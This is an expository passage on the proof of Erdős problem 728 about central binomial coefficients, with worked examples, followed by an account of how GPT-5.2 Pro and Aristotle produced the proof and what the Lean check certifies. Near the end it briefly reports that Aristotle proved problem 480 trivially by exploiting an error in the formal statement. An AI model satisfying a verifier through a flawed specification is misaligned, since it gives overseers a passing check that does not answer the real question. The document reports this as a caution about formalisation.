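The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the interval bound allows for an extra multiple of every power of p up to the highest one, and often some of these are missing. This loss becomes unimportant as m grows. When k is of order log m, it has only about log log m/log p digits in base p. The highest exponent V_p(m,k) is usually not much larger than that, whereas the carry count is usually about log m/(2 log p).

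### Primes above 2k

The condition V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m) holds for every m and every prime p > 2k. If p divides none of m+1, ..., m+k, then V_p(m,k) = 0 and the condition holds. Otherwise, let J = V_p(m,k), and let m+i be the number that p^J divides, where 1 ≤ i ≤ k.

The last J digits of m+i in base p are all 0, so the last J digits of m are those of p^J − i. The number p^J − 1 consists of J digits equal to p−1. Subtracting the remaining i−1 changes only the last digit, since i−1 is smaller than p. So m ends in J−1 digits equal to p−1, followed by the digit p−i.

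All of these digits are larger than p/2, because i ≤ k < p/2 gives p−i > p/2, and p−1 ≥ p−i. Each of the J digits therefore produces a carry when m is doubled, as required.

For example, let p = 101 and k = 45, and take m = 71,377. Then m + 30 = 71,407 = 7·101², so J = 2. In base 101, the digits of m are 6, 100 and 71. The last digit, 71, is 101 − 30, and both 71 and 100 are above 50.5. When m is doubled, 71 + 71 = 142 and 100 + 100 + 1 = 201 both produce carries. The digit 6 doesn't, so κ_101(m) = 2.

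The argument gives slightly more than the proof requires. Because p is larger than k, at most one of the k numbers is a multiple of p, so V_p(m,k) is the exponent of p in the entire product (m+1)···(m+k). For these primes, C(2m,m) contains every factor of p in the product, even though k! contains none. Only primes up to 2k can prevent the product from dividing C(2m,m).

The idea appears in Pomerance's 2015 article, which applies it to a single number m+k. The argument is modeled on a proof that m+1 always divides C(2m,m). The quotients C(2m,m)/(m+1) are the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, 132, ..., which are integers because they count combinatorial objects. Kummer's theorem also gives a direct proof. If p^J divides m+1, the last J base-p digits of m are all p−1, so each produces a carry when m is added to itself, even when p = 2. Hence p^J divides C(2m,m), and there are no difficult primes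 for k = 1.

Part of the argument still works for larger k and primes up to 2k. Suppose p^J divides m+i and k has d digits in base p. Of the last J digits of m, only the last d depend on i, and any others are still p−1 and still carry. So κ_p(m) falls short of J by at most d. Sothanaphan's proof avoids unusually high powers of the small primes through its choice of m, and doesn't use this bound.

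With m equal to a million and k = 45, the large-prime argument covers every prime above 90, leaving only 24 of the 78,498 primes below a million to check. Any of those 24 could still make the divisibility fail, and 7 does. In base 7, a million is 11333311. No digit is larger than 3, so doubling it produces no carry, and 7 doesn't divide C(2m,m). But 45 is 63 in base 7, and adding it to 11333311 produces one carry, in the second column from the right. So 7 divides C(1,000,045, 45), which therefore doesn't divide C(2m,m).

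### Three small cases

For m = 6 and k = 3, we have n = 12, a = 9 and b = 6. The central binomial coefficient is C(12,6) = 924, and C(9,3) = 84. Since 924/84 = 11, the product 9!·6! divides 12!·3!. It doesn't divide 12! alone, because 12!/(9!·6!) = 11/6.

The next table gives the exponents. The three numbers after 6 are 7, 8 and 9, with product 504.

| Prime p | Exponent in 7·8·9 | Exponent in 3! | Exponent in C(9,3) | V_p(6,3) | κ_p(6) |
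|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The divisibility holds because, for every prime p, the exponent of p in C(9,3) is at most κ_p(6). The two exponents are equal for 2, 3 and 7, and C(12,6) has an extra factor of 11, which is the quotient. The large-prime argument covers 7 and 11 because both are greater than 2k = 6. For p = 7, the last digit of m in base 7 is 6, so adding m to itself produces a carry.

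The simpler condition V_p ≤ κ_p fails here for both 2 and 3, because neither 8 nor 9 divides 924, even though 84 does. For p = 2, the interval bound allows 1 + 3 = 4 factors of 2 in the product 7·8·9, which has only 3. Dividing the product by 3! leaves 84, which has two factors of 2, as does 924.

With m = 5 and k = 3, we have n = 10, a = 8 and b = 5. Then C(10,5) = 252 and C(8,3) = 56, and 252/56 = 4.5 isn't an integer, because C(8,3) has more factors of 2 than C(10,5). The last of the three numbers 6, 7 and 8 is 2³, so V_2(5,3) = 3. This time the interval bound is exact, since 6·7·8 = 336 has four factors of 2 and 3! cancels one, leaving three in C(8,3). Adding 5 and 3 in base 2 gives the same count, because 101 + 11 = 1000 has three carries. Doubling 5 gives 101 + 101 = 1010, which has only two carries, so C(10,5) has only two factors of 2.

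For m = 5, only the prime 2 prevents 56 from dividing 252, because 2³ divides 56 but not 252. The prime 3 does not divide 56. The prime 7 divides both numbers exactly once, as the large-prime argument guarantees, because the last digit of 5 in base 7 is 5, which produces a carry when 5 is added to itself.

For m = 6 and k = 4, we have n = 12, a = 10 and b = 6. The binomial coefficient C(10,4) = 210 = 2·3·5·7 doesn't divide C(12,6) = 924, because 924 has no factor of 5. This is because 6 is written as 11 in base 5, and the addition 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries. Since 5 is larger than k, the factorial 4! has no factor of 5 to cancel the one in m + 4 = 10. The prime 2 isn't a problem here, because 924 has two factors of 2 and 210 has one.

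Checking every gap up to 6 for m = 6 shows that the divisibility can fail for one gap and hold again for a larger one.

| Gap k | a | C(6+k,k) | 924/C(6+k,k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 132 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 33 |
| 3 | 9 | 84 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 210 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 11 | 462 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 924 | 1 |

The first quotient, 132, is a Catalan number. The last two are easy solutions of a kind that the upper limits on a and b exclude for large n. One has a = n − 1 = 11 and b = 6, which divides n, and the other has a = n = 12.

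The failure at k = 4 also shows why the large-prime argument needs p > 2k rather than p > k. In base 5, the last digit of 6 is p − i = 5 − 4 = 1. This digit is below p/2 because i = 4 is above p/2, so it produces no carry.

The same thing happens for every k ≥ 2. By a theorem of Chebyshev, there is a prime p between k and 2k. For any j ≥ 1, let m = p^j + p − k. The only nonzero digits of m in base p are 1 and p−k, both below p/2, so p doesn't divide C(2m,m). But m + k = p^j + p is a multiple of p, while k! is not, so p divides C(m+k,k). For p = 5 and k = 4, j = 1 gives m = 6 again, and j = 2 gives m = 26. So for every gap k ≥ 2, the divisibility fails for infinitely many m, and the proof has to take the primes up to 2k into account when choosing m.

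## Small primes: why a suitable m must exist

Fix a constant c > 0 and a large whole number M, and let k = ⌊c log M⌋. The goal of the proof is to find a suitable m among the M+1 whole numbers from M to 2M. The inequality V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m) holds for every prime p above 2k, whatever m is, so m only has to satisfy it for the primes up to 2k. There are fewer than 2c log M of these, which is very small compared with M.

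Constructing m directly can make it too large for the gaps we want. By the Chinese remainder theorem, we can choose a last digit in each of several prime bases, and some whole number has all of them. We could therefore require a large last digit in every prime base up to 2k, but the smallest such number can be nearly as large as the product of those primes, which is roughly e^(2k). If m is that large, k is only about half of log m, and we want gaps of 10 log n or 1,000 log n. Choosing more than one digit per base makes m larger still.

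The proof shows that, for each prime up to 2k, very few of the M+1 integers m from M to 2M are unsuitable. The numbers of unsuitable m for all these primes add up to less than M+1, so at least one m is suitable for every prime.

### Two conditions on m

For a prime p ≤ 2k, the carry count κ_p(m) is usually about log M/(2 log p), while the highest exponent V_p(m,k) is usually only about log k/log p. The proof sets a threshold between these two values and requires κ_p(m) to be above it and V_p(m,k) to be below it.

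To count carries, we look only at the last

L_p = ⌊0.9 log M/log p⌋

digits of m in base p. This digit depth makes p^(L_p) at most M^0.9. Let X_p(m) be the number of these digits that are at least p/2. Each of them produces a carry whatever comes in from the right, so κ_p(m) ≥ X_p(m). We ignore any carries from middle digits or from further left.

The proof stops at 90 per cent of the digits because the leading digits of the numbers from M to 2M are far from evenly distributed. From 1,000 to 1,999, for instance, the first decimal digit is always 1, while each of the 100 possible pairs of last digits occurs exactly ten times. The last L_p digits of the numbers from M to 2M are almost as evenly distributed as those pairs.

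The share of digits that are at least p/2 is 1/2 for p = 2 and (p−1)/(2p) for odd p. Call this share θ_p. Its smallest value is 1/3, at p = 3. If all strings of L_p digits are equally likely, the average number of large digits is

μ_p = L_p·θ_p.

Sothanaphan calls m good for p if it satisfies two conditions:

- the carry condition, X_p(m) ≥ μ_p/2
- the no-spike condition, V_p(m,k) < ⌊log_p k⌋ + t, where t = ⌈10 log log M⌉.

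So m needs at least half the average number of large digits. In the no-spike condition, ⌊log_p k⌋ is the exponent of the largest power of p that is at most k. V_p(m,k) is always at least this exponent, and the condition allows it to be at most t−1 larger.

A small case shows why spikes matter. Let m = 1,013, which is 1111110101 in base 2. It has eight 1s, so its carry count is 8. None of the ten numbers from 1,014 to 1,023 has more than three factors of 2, but the next number is 1,024 = 2¹⁰, so raising k from 10 to 11 raises V_2(m,k) from 3 to 10, which is more than the carry count. The divisibility also fails at k = 11, because adding 11 to 1,013 in base 2 produces ten carries.

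The estimates work, for example, when c = 1 and log M = 6,000. Then M has 2,606 decimal digits, k is 6,000, and t is 87. The primes to check are those up to 12,000, the largest of which is 11,987.

| Prime p | Digit depth L_p | Average μ_p | μ_p/2 | ⌊log_p k⌋ + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,790 | 3,895 | 1,947.5 | 99 |
| 3 | 4,915 | 1,638.3 | 819.2 | 94 |
| 101 | 1,170 | 579.2 | 289.6 | 88 |
| 11,987 | 574 | 287.0 | 143.5 | 87 |

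If m is good for 11,987, adding m to itself in base 11,987 produces at least 144 carries, and none of the 6,000 numbers after m is divisible by 11,987⁸⁷. The margin is much wider for the smallest primes.

### Why the conditions are enough

The two conditions give the required inequality as long as the threshold for carries is at least as high as the threshold for spikes:

V_p(m,k) < ⌊log_p k⌋ + t ≤ μ_p/2 ≤ X_p(m) ≤ κ_p(m).

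Everything here is already known except the second step, ⌊log_p k⌋ + t ≤ μ_p/2, which involves only M, c and p, not m.

To prove it for large M, use θ_p ≥ 1/3, and note that rounding down reduces L_p by less than 1. Since p ≤ 2k ≤ 2c log M, we get

μ_p/2 ≥ L_p/6 ≥ (1/6)·(0.9 log M/log(2c log M) − 1).

This lower bound is the same for every prime up to 2k, and it grows like log M/log log M. Since ⌊log_p k⌋ is at most log k/log 2, and k is at most c log M, ⌊log_p k⌋ and t both grow no faster than a multiple of log log M. If we write y for log log M, we are comparing e^y/y with a multiple of y, so for any c the lower bound is larger once M is large enough.

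The comparison would work with any other constant in place of the 10 in t. The choice of constant only affects how large M must be.

### How often a remainder occurs

Both conditions depend on remainders. The remainder when m is divided by p^(L_p) determines the last L_p digits of m in base p, and p^j divides m+i exactly when m and −i have the same remainder when divided by p^j. So we need to know how many m from M to 2M leave a given remainder when divided by Q.

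Numbers with the same remainder are Q apart. Among M+1 consecutive integers, there are therefore at most

(M+1)/Q + 1

of them. (Sothanaphan has +2 here, which makes no difference later.) From 1,000 to 2,000, for example, the bound for Q = 16 is 1,001/16 + 1, or about 63.6, and there are in fact 63 multiples of 16.

If a set contains s of the Q possible remainders, then at most s(M+1)/Q + s of the numbers have a remainder in the set. The main term, s(M+1)/Q, is the count we would get if all remainders were equally common. The error is at most s, which is at most Q. When Q is p^(L_p), this is at most M^0.9, which is negligible compared with M. The digit depth includes the factor 0.9 because the error could be as large as the main term if Q were close to M.

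### Too few large digits

Each string of L base-p digits corresponds to exactly one remainder modulo p^L. We can therefore count the strings with at most half the average number of large digits by treating the digits as independent random choices. This is only a way of counting and requires no assumption about m.

The number X of large digits then behaves like the number of heads in L tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ_p. A standard estimate, the Chernoff bound, limits how often such a count falls far below its average μ. In the form given in *Probability & Statistics with Applications to Computing*, the probability that X ≤ (1−δ)μ is at most e^(−δ²μ/2), for any δ between 0 and 1. Setting δ = 1/2 gives

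probability that X ≤ μ/2 is at most e^(−μ/8).

To prove this case, we give each string the weight 2^(−X), so that every large digit halves it. Each digit contributes a factor of 1/2 with probability θ and 1 otherwise, so its average factor is 1 − θ/2. Since the digits are independent, the average weight of a string is (1 − θ/2)^L. This is at most e^(−θL/2) = e^(−μ/2), because 1 − y ≤ e^(−y) for every y.

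Now let r be the share of strings with X ≤ μ/2. Each of these has weight at least 2^(−μ/2), so together they contribute at least r·2^(−μ/2) to the average. Hence

r ≤ 2^(μ/2)·e^(−μ/2) = e^(−(1 − log 2)μ/2),

and (1 − log 2)/2 is about 0.153, which is more than 1/8.

A string of 16 binary digits has eight 1s on average. Of the 65,536 such strings, 2,517 (3.8 per cent) have four 1s or fewer. The bound e^(−1) is about 37 per cent, which is a poor estimate at this length, but the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of digits grows. For 160 binary digits it is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

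The count of remainders turns this into a count of m. At most p^(L_p)·e^(−μ_p/8) remainders have too few large digits, so the number of m from M to 2M that violate the carry condition for p is at most

(M+1)·e^(−μ_p/8) + M^0.9.

### Spikes

If m violates the no-spike condition for p, then one of m+1, ..., m+k is a multiple of p^(J+t), where J = ⌊log_p k⌋. For each i from 1 to k, the m for which m+i is such a multiple all have the same remainder. There are at most (M+1)/p^(J+t) + 1 of them. Adding this up over the k values of i gives at most

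k(M+1)/p^(J+t) + k

violations.

We chose J so that p^(J+1) is larger than k. Dividing k by p^(J+t) therefore leaves less than p^(1−t), and the number of violations is at most

(M+1)·p^(1−t) + k.

This is why the threshold is ⌊log_p k⌋ + t rather than t. The ⌊log_p k⌋ term compensates for having k numbers that might contain a spike, and the t term makes a spike rare.

The bound on how often these rare cases occur is weakest for the prime 2, where it is 2^(1−t). Since t ≥ 10 log log M, 2^(−t) is at most (log M)^(−10 log 2), or about (log M)^(−6.93). With log M = 6,000, the bound is 2⁻⁸⁶, or about 1 in 10²⁶.

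### Adding up the failures

There are at most 2k primes up to 2k. Let μ_min be the lower bound for μ_p from before,

μ_min = (1/3)·(0.9 log M/log(2c log M) − 1).

Then the number of m from M to 2M that violate either condition for at least one prime up to 2k is at most

(M+1)·(2k·e^(−μ_min/8) + 2k·2^(1−t)) + 2k·M^0.9 + 2k².

We want this to be less than M+1. The last two terms are easily small enough, since k is at most c log M. The spike term divided by M+1 is at most 4c·(log M)^(−5.93), which tends to 0 as M grows.

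The remaining term, 2k·e^(−μ_min/8), tends to 0 as M grows. The factor 2k grows with M, but e^(−μ_min/8) shrinks faster, because μ_min/8 is about 0.0375·log M/log(2c log M), while log(2k) is only about log log M. This is the same comparison as between the two thresholds.

For every large enough M, then, not all M+1 candidates are bad, so at least one m satisfies both conditions for every prime up to 2k. This is called the probabilistic method. *Probabilistic method notes* describes its basic form as proving that something exists by showing that a random choice has the desired properties with positive probability. Here the random choice is a number from M to 2M.

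Suppose 1 per cent of the candidates for m fail in base 3 and 1 per cent fail in base 5. Then at most 2 per cent fail in at least one base, so at least 98 per cent pass in both. This inequality, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent, so the proof uses nothing about how the digits of m in one base are related to its digits in another. The bound is enough here because failures are rare in each base and we want an m that avoids them all.

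It's much harder to show that several rare events happen together. The mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether C(2n,n) has no factor in common with 105 = 3·5·7 for infinitely many n. Doubling such an n must produce no carries in base 3, 5 or 7, as is the case for 1, 10 and 756. In his 2015 article, Pomerance gave a heuristic argument that there are infinitely many. If the three bases behave independently, the probability that a random n up to x works is more than x^(−0.98), so there should be at least x^0.02 examples up to x. But this argument multiplies the three probabilities, which the article doesn't justify. The proof for problem 728 only adds probabilities, so it doesn't need to assume independence.

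Pomerance's 2026 note also counts the m with too few carries and the m with spikes, and adds up the failures over the primes. It uses the same cutoff for both, D/log D, where D is the number of base-p digits available. With 600 digits, the cutoff is about 94. For almost all m, the carry count is above the cutoff and the highest exponent is at or below it, for every small prime at once. Using a single cutoff avoids comparing two thresholds, but counting the digit strings takes a little more work.

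### Completing the theorem

Let C₁ < C₂ and ε be the constants in the theorem, and choose any c strictly between C₁ and C₂. For each large M, let k = ⌊c log M⌋ as before and take a good m from M to 2M. Then set n = 2m, a = m+k and b = m.

For primes up to 2k, the two conditions give V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m). Larger primes satisfy this inequality automatically. The interval bound then implies that C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m), so a!b! divides n!(a+b−n)!. The limits εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1−ε)n hold for large n because a and b are close to n/2.

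It remains to check that the gap k lies in the logarithmic window. The upper limit is immediate, since n is larger than M:

k ≤ c log M < c log n < C₂ log n.

For the lower limit, note that n is at most 4M, so log M ≥ log n − log 4. Rounding down costs less than 1, and therefore

k > c log n − c log 4 − 1.

The right side is at least C₁ log n once (c − C₁)·log n ≥ c log 4 + 1, which holds for all large n. When the window from C₁ to C₂ is narrow, n must be larger. For example, with C₁ = 10, C₂ = 10.01 and c = 10.005, log n has to be nearly 3,000.

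Each M gives one triple. Starting again with an M larger than the last n gives another. Repeating this gives infinitely many triples, which proves the theorem.

### Almost every m works

Fewer than M+1 of the M+1 candidates are bad, so a suitable m exists, but the argument doesn't show which candidates are suitable.

In practice, a suitable m would be easy to find, because the proof shows that the share of bad candidates tends to 0 as M grows. When c = 1 and log M = 6,000, the bounds put that share below one in a million, so a number picked at random from the range would almost certainly work. A computer could confirm that it does by writing the number in about 1,400 prime bases and checking the 6,000 numbers after it for spikes.

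With a small change, the proof shows that for any constant c, almost all whole numbers m have the property that C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m) for every k up to c log m. We replace k in the proof with the slightly larger K = ⌊c log(2M)⌋, which is at least as large as any gap we need for m up to 2M. The estimates hardly change. Since V_p(m,k) can't decrease when k increases, an m that is good for K also works for every smaller gap. We then divide the numbers up to x into the ranges from x/2 to x, from x/4 to x/2, and so on. The share of bad m is close to 0 in every range except the lowest ones, which contain only a small part of the numbers up to x, so the bad m have density 0.

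Sothanaphan and Pomerance both prove density results of this kind, in fact for gaps that grow faster than log m.

The divisibility still fails for infinitely many m for every fixed k ≥ 2, but these failures have density 0.

### How large M has to be

"Large enough" means very large here. The next table gives the estimates for c = 1, with the constants as Sothanaphan wrote them. His version of the comparison between thresholds requires 3 more large digits than the proof needs, so the condition is μ_p/2 ≥ ⌊log_p k⌋ + t + 3. The tightest case is a prime just below 2k, where ⌊log_p k⌋ is 0 and μ_p/2 must be at least t + 3.

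| log M | Decimal digits of M | Lower bound for μ_p/2 | t + 3 | Bound on the share with too few large digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 435 | 19.6 | 73 | 15 |
| 2,100 | 913 | 37.6 | 80 | 0.35 |
| 5,600 | 2,433 | 89.9 | 90 | 0.000002 |
| 10,000 | 4,343 | 151.3 | 96 | less than 10⁻¹² |

The last column is the estimate 2k·e^(−μ_min/8), which covers all primes up to 2k together. At log M = 1,000 it is 15, which is useless because it only limits the number of bad m to fifteen times the number of candidates. It falls below 1/3, the limit used in Sothanaphan's proof, at about log M = 2,100. The threshold comparison starts to hold only at about log M = 5,600, when M has more than 2,400 digits.

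These figures reflect loose estimates more than the problem itself. The lower bound for μ_p/2 treats a third of all digits as large. This is exact for p = 3, but the primes near 2k determine how large M must be, and for them the share is almost a half. Using the true share and dropping the spare 3 lowers the required log M to about 3,200, so M would have about 1,390 digits. The constant 10 in t could also be much smaller. In a sharper version of the theorem, Sothanaphan takes t = ⌈log log M⌉, which is enough because the sum of p^(1−t) over all primes tends to 0 as t grows. The original proof did not need the best constants because the theorem only requires some finite starting point.

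Examples exist for values of m much too small for these bounds to apply. One is m = 1,013 from earlier, with k = 10. It gives n = 2,026, a = 1,023 and b = 1,013, so the gap a + b − n is 10, or about 1.3 log n. There are eight primes to check, those up to 2k = 20.

| Prime p | Digits of 1,013 in base p | κ_p(m) | V_p(m,10) | A number from 1,014 to 1,023 with this exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1111110101 | 8 | 3 | 1,016 = 2³·127 |
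| 3 | 1101112 | 4 | 2 | 1,017 = 3²·113 |
| 5 | 13023 | 3 | 1 | 1,015 = 5·203 |
| 7 | 2645 | 3 | 1 | 1,015 = 7·145 |
| 11 | 8, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,023 = 11·93 |
| 13 | 5, 12, 12 | 2 | 2 | 1,014 = 13²·6 |
| 17 | 3, 8, 10 | 2 | 1 | 1,020 = 17·60 |
| 19 | 2, 15, 6 | 1 | 0 | no multiple of 19 |

The carry count is at least the highest exponent in every row, so 1,023!·1,013! divides 2,026!·10!. The same table covers every smaller gap for m = 1,013.

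The general estimates are too weak to account for this example. With M = 1,000 and c = 1.5, k is again 10, but t is 20, so the no-spike condition allows up to 22 factors of 2 in a single number. No m up to 2,000 has more than 11 binary digits, so C(2m,m) has at most 11 factors of 2. The no-spike condition wouldn't even exclude k = 11, where divisibility fails because of the spike at 1,024.

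## The versions of the proof and what the computer check certifies

The proof in the last two sections follows Sothanaphan's write-up, which is the last of six texts. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced the other five, mostly between 4 and 6 January 2026. They don't all prove the same thing, and a computer has checked only some of them.

### From the first attempt to the write-up

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The model made little headway when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem sound easier than it was. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing the problem was the first open Erdős problem that a language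 model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had already settled it in a 1977 paper.

On 4 January Barreto announced a proof for problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step. The website still worded the question vaguely, and the proof settled only a weak reading of it. The forum counted the proof as a partial result.

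The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had by then agreed on, in which the constant can be arbitrarily large. Large constants are harder because solutions then need the factor k! when n is large. GPT-5.2 Pro said it could, and Aristotle used its answer to produce a new Lean proof on 6 January.

That same day Boris Alexeev, another forum participant, ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable proof from the simplified file.

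| Date (January 2026) | Text | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| by 4 January | argument for a weak reading | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| by 4 January | Lean proof of that reading | Aristotle |
| 5 January | argument extended to every constant | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 6 January | Lean proof of the agreed version | Aristotle |
| 6 January | simplified Lean proof | Aristotle, run by Alexeev |
| revised until 27 January | write-up in ordinary mathematics | Sothanaphan, with ChatGPT |

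Press accounts shorten this sequence. Quanta Magazine and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* both date the solution to 4 January, and the latter describes it as a proof of a "tightened version" of the problem. Sothanaphan separates the two attempts and dates the full result to 6 January. His account is more detailed, and he took part in the forum.

### Errors along the way

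GPT-5.2 Pro's argument had some minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically, as The Decoder reports without saying what they were.

Aristotle uses an informal argument as a guide, but it must output code that Lean accepts. If a step in the argument is false as written, Lean will not accept any proof of it, so Aristotle has to find a true statement that can replace it in the argument.

The count of remainders from the last section can illustrate a harmless error, though not one that GPT-5.2 Pro made. Suppose a proof stated that at most (M+1)/Q of the numbers from M to 2M are multiples of Q. This is false, because there are two multiples of 1,000 from 1,000 to 2,000, while the bound is only 1.001. Adding 1 to the bound corrects it, and the rest of the proof still works because the extra term is tiny compared with M. An error in the comparison between carries and spikes would be much more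 serious, since the whole argument depends on it.

A human referee might miss the first kind of slip or let it pass. Lean rejects both kinds, so any error still in GPT-5.2 Pro's text on 5 January does not affect whether the theorem is true.

### Which text is the proof?

The certainty that the theorem is true comes from the Lean code. Either file from 6 January is enough, because Lean checks each from beginning to end and the simplified one doesn't rely on the earlier one. The write-up is much better for understanding why the theorem is true.

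ChatGPT drafted much of the write-up's wording. Sothanaphan rewrote many passages and says he checked everything by hand, to about the standard he would want before submitting to a journal. Others in the forum also used AI tools to turn the Lean proof into prose. Tao found an early attempt readable but "still somewhat clunky", according to The Decoder, and a later one "within ballpark of an acceptable standard for a research paper."

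The write-up includes a list that matches its lemmas to those in Alexeev's file. These are the main ones for the small primes:

| Step in the proof | Name in the Lean file |
|---|---|
| Over all primes up to 2k, few m have too few large digits | `lemma_sum_bad_carries_small` |
| For one prime, few m have a spike nearby | `lemma_spike_count_bound` |
| Over all primes up to 2k, the spikes still rule out few m | `lemma_sum_bad_spikes_le_bound` |
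| Some m from M to 2M is good for every prime up to 2k | `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` |
| The final theorem | `erdos_728_fc` |

The "any_c" in the fourth name presumably refers to the constant in k = ⌊c log M⌋, which can be any positive number.

The two texts don't match line by line. The Lean file uses a lemma about proportions: if Q is at most M^0.9 and a set contains s of the Q possible remainders modulo Q, then the share of m from M to 2M with a remainder in the set is at most s/Q + 2/M^0.1. Sothanaphan states this lemma but never uses it, because he works directly with the number of such m. His method also doesn't need the limit on Q.

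Some single sentences in the write-up take much more work to prove in Lean. For example, a mathematician can see at a glance that k·e^(−μ_min/8) tends to 0, but the Lean file has to include a proof that the expression falls below the required bound for all sufficiently large M. The step that adds up all the bad m is split across several auxiliary lemmas in the Lean file.

The write-up's appendices also contain results stronger than the Lean theorem, some of which came from later conversations with ChatGPT. Sothanaphan edited and checked those himself, and the computer check of Alexeev's file does not cover them.

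### The statement in Lean

To know what a Lean proof proves, one has to read its final statement. The statement of problem 728 in Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, an open collection of unsolved problems in Lean, takes only a few lines. In words, it is:

For every sufficiently small ε > 0, and for all C > 0 and C′ > C, there are natural numbers a, b and n, with n > 0, such that

- a > εn and b > εn
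- a!b! divides n!(a+b−n)!
- a+b > n + C log n
- a+b < n + C′ log n.

In the Lean version, "True" and an equivalence sign come before all this. They record that the answer to the question is yes, because a statement equivalent to "True" is true.

"Sufficiently small" means that there is a positive δ such that the rest holds for every ε between 0 and δ. Some such restriction is necessary because with ε = 0.6, for instance, a+b would be more than 1.2n, so the gap would be more than 0.2n, which is far above C′ log n for large n. The construction with b = n/2 works for every ε below 1/2, so δ can be 1/2.

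The order of the clauses matters too, because a, b and n come after ε, C and C′ and can therefore depend on all three. If they came first, a single triple's value of k/log n would have to lie in every window, which is impossible because some windows don't overlap.

Subtraction could cause trouble here because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so any result below 0 becomes 0. With a = b = 3 and n = 10, for example, a + b − n would be 0, and the divisibility clause would become "3!·3! divides 10!·0!", which is true (the quotient is 100,800) but has nothing to do with the question. The third clause rules this out. For positive n, log n is at least 0, so a + b has to be larger than n, and the subtraction then gives the ordinary answer.

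Lean also sets log 0 to 0, so at n = 0 the last two clauses would require a+b to be both more than 0 and less than 0. At n = 1, where log n really is 0, they would require a+b to be both more than 1 and less than 1. Every solution therefore has n ≥ 2, and the condition n > 0 is unnecessary but harmless.

The statement requires only one triple in each window. Every window can be split into infinitely many separate smaller ones, so the statement implies that there are infinitely many triples, with arbitrarily large n.

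The Lean statement is slightly weaker than the theorem in the write-up, which holds for every ε below 1/2. For ε = 0.49, the theorem gives triples with a and b both between 0.49n and 0.51n. The Lean statement covers only "sufficiently small" ε, meaning ε below some δ, and on its own it would allow δ to be 0.01. The difference doesn't matter mathematically, because in the construction b is exactly n/2 and a is larger by only a multiple of log n. But proving the theorem as Sothanaphan words it requires looking at the construction as well as the Lean statement.

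### What the check covers

Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. The result of the check doesn't depend on how Aristotle found the proof.

The check shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses. Most of these definitions, such as those of the factorial and the logarithm, come from Mathlib, Lean's large shared mathematics library. Proofs that use Mathlib normally depend on at most three axioms. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one is a technical rule for treating equivalent objects as equal. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and readers can use this list to check whether a proof is incomplete. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, but the list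 then contains an extra entry.

So a sceptical reader can skip thousands of steps and concentrate on the statement. The remaining risks are a bug in the kernel or a faulty definition in the library, both unlikely for a theorem about factorials, logarithms and divisibility.

Lean cannot check whether the statement is the question that Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus meant to ask. Without the clause a+b < n + C′ log n, the easy solution a = b = n would be enough, and Lean would accept that very short proof too.

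Something similar had happened with problem 480. The mathematical physicist John Baez reported in late 2025 that Aristotle had found a trivial proof by using an error in the formal statement. Problem 124, which Rute, Buzzard and Bloom (2025) discussed in the Lean community's online chat, was less clear-cut. Its formal statement matched a question that Erdős had asked in at least one source, as Thomas Bloom, who founded the Erdős Problems website, confirmed. Bloom also confirmed that the Lean proof was correct. But the question turned out to be very easy, and hardly anyone would have cared about the answer. Bloom doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously before.

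A note on accuracy in Google DeepMind's collection warns that formalising statements without proofs is inherently challenging. One reason is that attempting a proof tests the statement, and an open problem hasn't had that test yet. If a condition is missing, the proof often turns out to be suspiciously short or impossible to complete.

A computer check doesn't show that the formal statement matches the original question, so people still compare the two. The research group Epoch AI built a benchmark of 68 formal conjectures from the Erdős Problems website and took 50 of the statements from Google DeepMind's collection. It used an automated system to formalise the 17 problems that the collection lacked, then had Bloom review the results. For problem 728, the forum and Google DeepMind made the comparison. The best evidence that they got it right is the 1975 text and the fact that the alternatives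 are trivial.

### Did the AI systems work alone?

Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt. Sothanaphan uses stronger wording, calling it the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system".

The accounts describe the same events but differ in how much importance they give the feedback. After the first proof, the forum worked out which version of the problem was worth solving, and Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to prove that version. His question gave the model its next goal and may also have been a mild hint that the extension was possible, since people rarely ask for one they think is hopeless. But it contained no step of the proof.

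Around the time of the second proof, some people mistakenly thought that GPT-5.2 Pro's new answer had used a human's mathematical observation, in which case the result would not have counted as autonomous. Barreto explained that nobody had supplied such an observation, and Tao vouched for the result's autonomous status, which helped settle the matter in the forum.

This evidence is testimony, and the Lean file can't confirm it. The code establishes that the theorem is true, but it would look the same if a person had suggested the main idea. The testimony is still fairly good, because Barreto ran the systems and had publicly admitted his mistake over problem 333 less than two weeks earlier.

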